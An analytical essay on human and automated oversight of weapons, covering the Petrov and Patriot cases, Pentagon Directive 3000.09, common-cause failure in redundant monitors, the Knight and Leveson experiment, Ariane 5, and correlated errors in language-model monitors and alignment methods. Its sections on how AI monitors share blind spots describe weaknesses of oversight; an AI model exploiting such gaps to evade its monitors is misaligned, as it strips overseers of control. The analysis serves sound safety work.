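On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

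Petrov is the standard example of a person who caught what a machine had missed. His case also weakens the objection that the NORAD alarms came when nobody expected a war. But he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and he believed a different officer on duty that night might have reported the alarm as real. He had no authority to launch anything, and several more senior people would have had to act on his report, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

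### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twenty years later, American crews supervising Patriot batteries twice failed to stop a mistaken shot. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, and both men on board died. A British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes:

- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure.
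- Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, because they had to cover missiles from all over the world.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on false alarms.

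The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, so a slower response would have been safer.

Ten days later, after a false track and a misunderstood order, a Patriot shot down the US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that friend-or-foe identification was poor, that batteries received too little information from other air-defence sensors, and that the operating procedures were largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that 41,000 coalition sorties among dozens of Patriot batteries had given the system millions of chances to make a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

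The inquiries support the view that people need more control, but they also show that a person can be present without having much control. The training also complicates Scharre's argument about human variety. Soldiers may be less likely than machines to make identical mistakes, but teaching every crew to trust the same software makes their mistakes more alike.

### What supervision leaves the operator

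Bode and Watts examined the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems in a report published by the University of Southern Denmark with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex" because the operator has little to do most of the time, then has to judge within seconds whether a complicated machine is right.

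Bode and Watts think no government openly chose this arrangement. Each new automatic function seemed reasonable at the time, but together they changed what armed forces consider a normal role for an operator. Bode and Watts fear that this unspoken standard will undermine any future treaty on human control, because states could sign the treaty and keep using their air defences as before.

They set three conditions for real control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. He or she must also understand the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's choice. Petrov largely met these conditions, and the crew that shot down the Tornado did not:

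| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Patriot crew, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the system and its weaknesses | Knew that the satellites were new and distrusted them | Had little training in recognising false alarms |
| Understands the situation | Could compare the satellites' report with other information | Lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| Can question the machine | Had several minutes, and was willing to doubt it | Had about a minute, and was trained to trust it |

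The comparison suggests that human supervision works when the operator has time, training and a second source of information. But it rests on only two cases, and the study's own detailed analysis covers only four systems, all of which shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They include the systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Such cases can show how supervision fails but not how often. News reports rarely cover an operator who correctly vetoes a shot, and without a count of those vetoes nobody can say how reliable human supervisors are.

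Bode and Watts call training necessary but "not a panacea". They want international law to include their three conditions and would bar armed forces from going beyond them. A weapon that acts too quickly for anyone to question its choice would not meet these conditions, however well it worked.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

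The rule on ending an engagement is more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator before continuing. This covers two of the limits that advocates want, area and time, but the directive gives no figures for either and sets no maximum number of shots. It also requires weapons to stay within other relevant constraints, so a commander could impose a cap on shots without a change to the rules.

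The directive also requires a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. Most automated defences are exempt from this review. A supervised weapon is exempt if it targets objects, not people, and protects a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, from a sudden or massed attack. The same exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on human judgement and on ending an engagement.

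For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but this power does not cover the basic rule on human judgement.

An exempt weapon must have a supervisor who can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a standard close to Scharre's measure of risk. But the Pentagon also says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". It wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level, and under the directive officials judge what is acceptable.

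The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition either, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. In Just Security's example of the trouble this can cause, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a target that a person has chosen. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would be a new choice that a person has to make.

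Armed forces sometimes keep more human control than is technically necessary. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review the rules every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Just Security reported that the revision was still pending in late July. There was no public sign of it by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished it without announcing it.

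The memorandum does not specify how much human judgement the new version should require. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. That definition would suit advocates of both monitoring machines and human supervision, because it leaves open who or what does the correcting.

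The new policy also makes it harder for suppliers to limit how the military uses their AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. In February the Pentagon had argued with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. Under the new policy, the government would have to set any limits on use.

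### The talks in Geneva

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 government experts in Geneva agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

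At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. A majority could in principle write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind countries that refused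 to join, possibly including those with the most advanced weapons.

### The case against relying on people

Critics reply that people are too slow, trust machines too readily and cannot supervise the number of weapons that armies want. The Patriot inquiries support the first two complaints, and the third can be shown mostly with arithmetic. If each drone needs one decision every ten minutes and each decision takes a person 30 seconds, one person can supervise 20 drones, and 1,000 drones need 50 people working without breaks. If all 1,000 drones need a decision in the same minute during a raid, the 50 supervisors can deal with only 100 of them, and the other 900 must wait or act without approval.

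The Pentagon's plans make this a practical problem. The new Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to the memo that Vincent obtained. A force that needed a trained supervisor for every 20 drones would be harder to scale and would save less money.

This objection is much stronger against supervision than against limits. An officer can set the same boundary, time limit and cap for 1,000 drones before they take off, and the limits don't depend on anyone watching the drones. But a mistake in the boundary would affect all 1,000.

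Limiting automation also has military drawbacks. Suppose 30 drones attack a base whose defences must stop after ten shots and wait for permission. If the link to the officer is down, at least 20 get through. A limit on shots that is set too low could be as deadly as the clock error that kept Patriot from firing at Dhahran. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may react faster and can keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications.

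Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to defences against drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, but officials who reject a request must sign a written explanation, which may make them less willing to refuse.

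How much a limit on automation weakens a defence depends heavily on what the weapon does. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, its targets are usually easy to identify, and holding fire may get the crew killed. A drone that searches a wide area for hours is more likely to meet something its designers did not expect, and its operators often have time to wait for a decision. Limiting the drone's automation therefore improves safety more, and reduces military effectiveness less, than limiting the ship's. The Pentagon's exemption for close defence follows roughly the same reasoning, though it also covers networked systems, whose errors can spread further than those of a single gun.

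Commanders may also loosen limits at the worst moment. An officer who can raise a cap from 10 shots to 30 will be most tempted to do so during a heavy raid, when operators are busiest and least able to check what the software is doing. Loading fewer missiles removes the temptation, but the crew will run out if the raid is real and larger than planned.

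## Do the layers fail independently?

Multiplying several monitors' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the monitors fail independently. They don't in a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail together from one cause, such as a cut cable that disconnects every monitor or a mistake in the requirements that all their programmers followed.

Redundancy has worked well in hardware because parts mostly fail by wearing out, and two pumps of the same make seldom wear out in the same hour. But software does not wear out, and identical copies of it fail under the same conditions, as they did on the F-22s over the Pacific.

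### The beta-factor model

Nuclear safety analysts introduced a simple way to put a number on shared causes in the 1970s. Let p be the share of faults that each layer misses, and let b (for beta) be the share of those misses that are common to all the layers. All n layers can then miss a fault either because a shared cause defeats them or because each fails for reasons of its own. The chance that they all miss it is approximately:

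bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

If three layers each miss one fault in ten, and a tenth of those misses are shared by all three, then the probability that all three miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. This is about eleven times the probability for independent layers, which is 0.001.

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
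| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

A fourth layer barely helps, because adding layers doesn't reduce the shared miss rate of 0.01. Keeping three layers but halving b to 0.05 would cut the joint miss rate to 0.0059. An army with money for one more monitor might therefore do better to spend it making the existing three less alike.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, although in practice it may defeat two out of three. Engineers can estimate b for pumps and valves from long records of failures, but new military software has no such records, so its value of b is largely a matter of judgement. The result depends heavily on that judgement, because with three or more layers the joint miss rate is nearly proportional to b.

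### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming is the most direct attempt to make software fail independently. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some systems use two versions and compare their outputs. Airbus did this for the slats and flaps of the A310, where the system disconnected if the two outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways did it for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red when the programs disagreed. Some supporters thought voting would allow each version to be less reliable than a single program would have to be.

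Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The task came from an aerospace company and resembled part of a missile defence system. Each program read up to 100 radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

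Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. The gap was far wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one was expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

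Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three echoes lie on a straight line if they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which echo it is measured from, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of all the faults affected more than one program. A shared education doesn't explain this well, since the shared faults appeared at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of the shared faults.

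Voting still helped. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times, making it 15 to 20 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed only about once, an improvement of more than 600 times over a single program.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later experiment at UCLA in which six programs had very few identical faults.

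Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study did not test for independence. It ran only 1,000 inputs, probably too few to reveal joint failures as rare as theirs, and it counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and this harms a majority vote as much as if the faults were identical. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to write different programs.

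One of the critics, Mark Joseph, did not think Knight and Leveson should count it as a wrong result when two of three programs are wrong in different ways, because the voter then finds no majority and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer when one is needed is also a failure. Who is right depends on whether the machine has a safe state to fall back on. A railway signal can turn red when its programs disagree, but a missile battery that gives no answer during a raid leaves its base undefended.

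The most convincing support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, it ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, another of the critics, was on the team. Both experiments used students and fairly small programs, so neither gives a value of b for a modern air defence, but they are much better evidence that separate teams don't guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming as though the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

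### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why programmers who never meet might produce programs that fail together. Imagine everyone who could have written the software. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these people whose programs would get it wrong, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

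chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate. If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p² alone. A variance cannot be negative, so programs picked in this way never do better on average than independent failure would predict. They match that prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that all programmers handle 99 out of 100 inputs correctly, but half of them get the hundredth wrong. An average program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0025 per cent of inputs. But on average both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25 per cent of all inputs and a hundred times as many.

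Voting can make errors more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong about 65 per cent of the time. In air defence, such inputs might include a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or two aircraft whose tracks cross.

The theory explains shared failures better than it predicts them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that engineers can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies from one input to another, so they can't say how much less reliable a given system is than one whose parts fail independently.

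### When the methods differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population of programmers using the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own hard inputs, and the formula becomes:

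chance that both fail = p(A) × p(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than two independent programs. In 1983, for example, sunlight on high clouds triggered a false alarm from the Soviet warning satellites, but a ground radar does not detect sunlight.

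To see how much difference is enough, suppose again that each program fails half the time on 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Inputs on which both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 100 times as many |
| One in 10 | 0.025% | 10 times as many |
| One in 100 | 0.0025% | The same |
| None | 0 | Better |

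Independence is a demanding standard. Two methods that share only a tenth of their hard inputs still fail together ten times as often as independent methods would. But they fail together only a tenth as often as two methods that share all their hard inputs, so partial differences are useful.

### The backup on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and motion, and the flight computer could switch to the backup if the main unit failed. The units had identical hardware and software, in nearly the same design as on the smaller Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives this sequence:

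1. Both units were still running a routine that had no purpose after lift-off. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The backup unit registered an error and shut down, as its specification required.
3. In the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, the main unit did the same.
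4. The main unit sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off the boosters. This triggered the self-destruct system.

Engineers had provided the backup in case a unit broke down at random. Shutting down a unit and switching to the other makes sense after such a breakdown, but neither unit was broken. The board blamed a culture that dealt only with random hardware failures and assumed software was correct until someone showed otherwise. In the beta-factor model, b was 1 for this fault.

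The engineers had also come close to preventing it. They had identified seven values that might be too large to convert and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values could never get that large.

The self-destruct system did work. Unlike the other layers, it responded to the physical break between the boosters and the main stage, so the bad data could not affect it. But by then it could only limit the damage on the ground.

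### When the monitors are learned models

A monitor may be a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Two such monitors can share a weakness even if their makers shared no code, because they may have learned from similar data. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are easier for outside researchers to test than military software.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among the 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 33 per cent. Among the 349, whose questions had more options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

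More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The most accurate model available as a monitor may therefore also be the most likely to repeat the errors of an accurate machine.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. The markers overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A monitor that works this way approves the errors it shares with the machine it monitors.

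These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring the latter. It found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had failed independently at equal rates, each would have had to get about 89 per cent of the questions wrong to produce that many. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

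*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet on 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right.

The last figure suggests that a veto would catch more errors than a vote. If any disagreement among the 15 models raised an alarm, a wrong answer could pass unnoticed only on the 1.6 per cent of questions that all of them got wrong. But the alarm would also go off whenever a single weak model disagreed with 14 correct ones, so there would be many false alarms.

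Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming because they make extra versions of a program easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. The results on shared errors give reason to doubt that programs written by different models would fail independently. But those results come from multiple-choice questions, and errors in code or target recognition may not follow the same pattern.

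Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model, with a b of only 0.1, they all fail together once in 100 cases.

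Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheaper methods, which train a model on feedback from people or from other models, share almost all their weaknesses because they depend on the same basic training process. For example, all three may fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The methods with the most distinctive weaknesses tend to cost more or to produce a less capable system.

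One promising pair combines debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers read and adjust a model's internal activity. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But both could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Dung and Mai found this weakness in six of the seven methods.

Their analysis rests on judgement, not measurement, and they call it exploratory. It covers training methods but not monitoring during use. It is relevant to defence mainly because it links cost to similarity. A contractor can save money by reusing the first monitor's data and tools to build a second, but the two will then probably share many weaknesses.

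### What makes layers differ in practice

Two layers can differ in several respects, and each difference removes some shared causes but not others:

| What the layers do not share | What this guards against | What could still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A broken or badly aligned radar | Interference that affects both radars |
| Physical principle | Conditions that fool one type of sensor, such as sunlight on clouds | A computer that mishandles the data from both |
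| Team | One programmer's slip | A mistake that many programmers make |
| Specification | A wrong requirement, as on the Mars Polar Lander | A false belief about the enemy that both authors hold |
| Supplier | One company's defective chip or code | A part that both companies buy from the same source |
| Power and network | A power cut or a lost link, as in the Starlink outage | A missile that hits the site |

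Learned monitors can also fail together if they share training data. Two monitors trained on the same pictures of tanks, for example, may both miss a tank under unfamiliar camouflage.

Some of these differences have better evidence than others. Knight and Leveson's results show that using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent. Using a different supplier may also help less than a buyer would expect. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions and 7 on the other, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

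Sensors that work on different physical principles have a better record. They helped officers recognise the NORAD alarms as false, but only because their data also bypassed the faulty equipment.

An air-defence battery might use recognition software to label each radar track. A second recognition program from another company may make the same mistakes. A program that checks only speed and altitude is less likely to, but if it shares a radar with the recognition software, a false track from that radar can still cause errors in both. A launch counter in the firing circuit uses no radar data, so a false track cannot corrupt its count, but it also has no information about the target. In this example, layers that have less in common with the recognition software are also less able to judge whether a particular shot is right.

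### Testing for shared failures

Engineers can look for shared failures by fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a system to see which layers catch them. They might corrupt a message, feed in false radar echoes, stop a clock or cut the power to a rack of computers. They need to record the result for each fault and each layer, because overall miss rates do not show whether the layers miss the same faults.

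Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults and each of two monitors misses 100. If the monitors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same faults. If they both miss the same 40 instead, the beta-factor formula gives a b of about 0.36. Adding a third monitor with the same weaknesses would reduce the number of faults missed by all the monitors only from 40 to about 36. The engineers could then examine those 40 faults and build a monitor to catch them.

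A test like this could have saved Ariane 5. The board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the reference unit simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test because the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers simulated complete flights many times, but with software models instead of the real units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a test of the whole system with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible.

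Testing the whole system also matters for AI. Xing and Lin argue that engineers cannot assure an AI system's reliability one layer at a time, because weaknesses in different layers may be linked. They want monitoring that compares data from several layers, since an anomaly may show up only when the data are compared.

Fault injection is limited because the testers choose the faults, and they may overlook the same cases as the programmers. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. An independent team that had never seen the design might choose more varied faults, but it could still fail to imagine the same cases.

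Testing also cannot confirm a rate of joint failure as low as civil aviation's one in a billion. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace experiments. Fault injection is much more useful for finding a large b than for proving that b is tiny.

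### How far the evidence supports each view

Monitoring layers that are not fully independent can still be valuable. A group of three programs that fails a fifteenth as often as one is a considerable improvement, and even a stack with a b of 0.1 misses about a tenth as many faults as a single monitor. But the evidence does not support multiplying the layers' miss rates together unless someone has measured how often the layers fail on the same faults.

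Critics are right that shared causes of failure are common, and that adding similar layers soon stops helping. This evidence gives less support to their stronger claim that extra layers can make a system less safe. On average, voting made Knight and Leveson's programs more reliable, and the backup on Ariane 5 didn't help but did no harm. The rule that shut down both of the rocket's healthy units fits the critics' argument better, because engineers had added it as a precaution.

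Shared failures strengthen the case for limits most of all, because a limit can still work when every monitor has missed the fault. Suppose the drone boat fires all 12 of its missiles whenever its monitors fail. With the miss rates in the beta-factor table, adding a fourth monitor to three would reduce the average number of wrong shots by about 6 per cent. Loading two missiles instead of 12 would reduce it by 83 per cent, but the boat could then defend itself only twice.

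## Can a monitor act in time without stopping a defence that works?

A monitor is no use if it acts after the missile has hit, even if it finds every fault. Engineers can speed it up by letting it act on less evidence, but it will then stop more weapons that were working properly.

### Adding up the seconds

To prevent harm, a monitor has to detect a problem, decide what to do and transmit a command, and the command has to take effect. It acts in time only if:

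detection + decision + transmission + effect < time until harm

If an air defence fails to fire, the harm comes when the incoming missile hits. If it is about to fire a gun at a friendly aircraft, the monitor has to act earlier, before the first round leaves the barrel, because nobody can call back a burst.

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi anti-ship missile about a mile away in the Red Sea (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). At 1,100 km/h, Tollast's approximate speed for one Houthi cruise missile, it would have been about five seconds from the ship. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that a defence official confirmed the distance but would not explain why the crew had not used a longer-range weapon.

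Ballistic missiles leave little more time. In a CBS interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, put the time from launch to impact at about 75 seconds. A destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot.

The table compares three ways of checking the Gravely's gun. It allows an officer nine seconds to decide, which is Cooper's figure. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high communications satellite and back down, and a monitor ashore needs one such trip to receive the data and another to send its command. The other times are rough assumptions.

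| Who checks | Detection | Decision | Transmission | Effect | Total | Distance the missile flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the ship | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 150 m |
| Automatic monitor ashore | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 1 s | 310 m |
| Officer on the ship | 2 s | 9 s | 0 s | 1 s | 12 s | 3.7 km |

The officer is seven seconds too late when the missile is a mile away. The monitor ashore is fast enough, but only while its radio link works, and an enemy firing missiles may also be jamming that link.

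The captain therefore has to decide earlier. A cruise missile flying at 600 miles per hour gives a ship one to two minutes between detection and impact, according to Military Times' *False alarm may have triggered U.S. Navy warship's missile defense system* (2016). That is long enough to put the Phalanx gun into automatic mode. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun then searches, tracks, fires and judges the result by itself. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained USS Carney in the Red Sea, told reporters that he needed "100% confidence" in his watch teams and systems, according to Task & Purpose. He could hardly have worked without that confidence when he had only seconds to respond, but crews that trust a system completely are also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

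A drone that loses radio contact may have hours of flying left but need stopping within seconds. At 100 km/h, it would reach a forbidden zone 500 metres away in 18 seconds. The Starlink failure of August 2025 cut off Navy drone boats for almost an hour. In an outage like that, only a monitor on board can respond in time, because neither a person nor a computer at base can reach the drone.

The monitor has to predict far enough ahead for the drone to turn away, which means at least 140 metres if turning takes five seconds. To save power, the drone monitor that Duracz and colleagues designed collects extra position data only when its prediction is uncertain. If collecting more would use too much power, it orders a change of course. They warn that overcautious settings can cause needless corrections or even make a stable machine unstable.

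Missile warning leaves the most time. In the NORAD false alarm of 1979, officers took six to eight minutes to establish that there was no attack. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, leaving more than 20 to respond. But the display that day showed missiles launched from submarines, which could arrive in perhaps ten minutes if fired from near the coast. The same check would then have left the president two to four minutes.

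| Situation | Time until harm | Person | Remote automatic monitor | Monitor on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, missile a mile away | About 5 seconds | Too slow | In time while the link works | In time |
| Drone out of contact, 500 metres from a forbidden zone | About 18 seconds | No link | No link | In time |
| Warning of missiles from another continent | About 30 minutes | In time | In time | In time |

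A ship has to respond before an incoming missile hits it, but armed forces often choose their own pace. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay on human control and cyberattack, attributes much of the pressure for speed to a military doctrine from the 1970s and 1980s that officers should decide faster than the enemy. The essay accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical and calls for more human control elsewhere.

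The same essay cites Alan Turing's halting problem as a reason to doubt that computer code can check other code. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But a monitor that checks whether a drone is about to cross a line on a map does not need to solve that problem, and false alarms are a more serious difficulty for it.

### Why most alarms would be false

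Suppose that one engagement in 100,000 is out of control. A monitor detects 99 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest. In 10 million engagements, 100 are out of control, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

A second monitor can help or hurt, depending on how the designers combine the two. The table assumes that all the monitors are equally good and make their mistakes independently:

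| Rule for stopping the weapon | Runaways missed, out of 100 | Sound engagements stopped, out of 10 million | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two monitors must agree | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Either of two can stop it | 0.01 | 199,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two out of three must agree | 0.03 | 3,000 | 1 in 31 |

Requiring two monitors to agree before stopping the weapon cuts false stops by 99 per cent but doubles the misses. Letting either one stop it nearly eliminates misses but nearly doubles false stops. Requiring two out of three to agree produces fewer false stops and fewer misses than a single monitor, which is why engineers like it. But waiting for a second monitor to agree can make a vote slower than a single monitor's decision.

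These gains shrink quickly if the monitors share weaknesses. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms come from causes that affect both, two monitors that must agree will stop about 10,800 sound engagements instead of 1,000, and only about one stop in 110 will be justified.

Whether a stop is worthwhile also depends on how much harm it does. A single monitor stops about 1,000 sound engagements for every runaway it catches. Stopping on every alarm therefore reduces total harm only if a runaway is at least about 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. If two independent monitors must agree before a stop, a runaway needs to be only about ten times as harmful.

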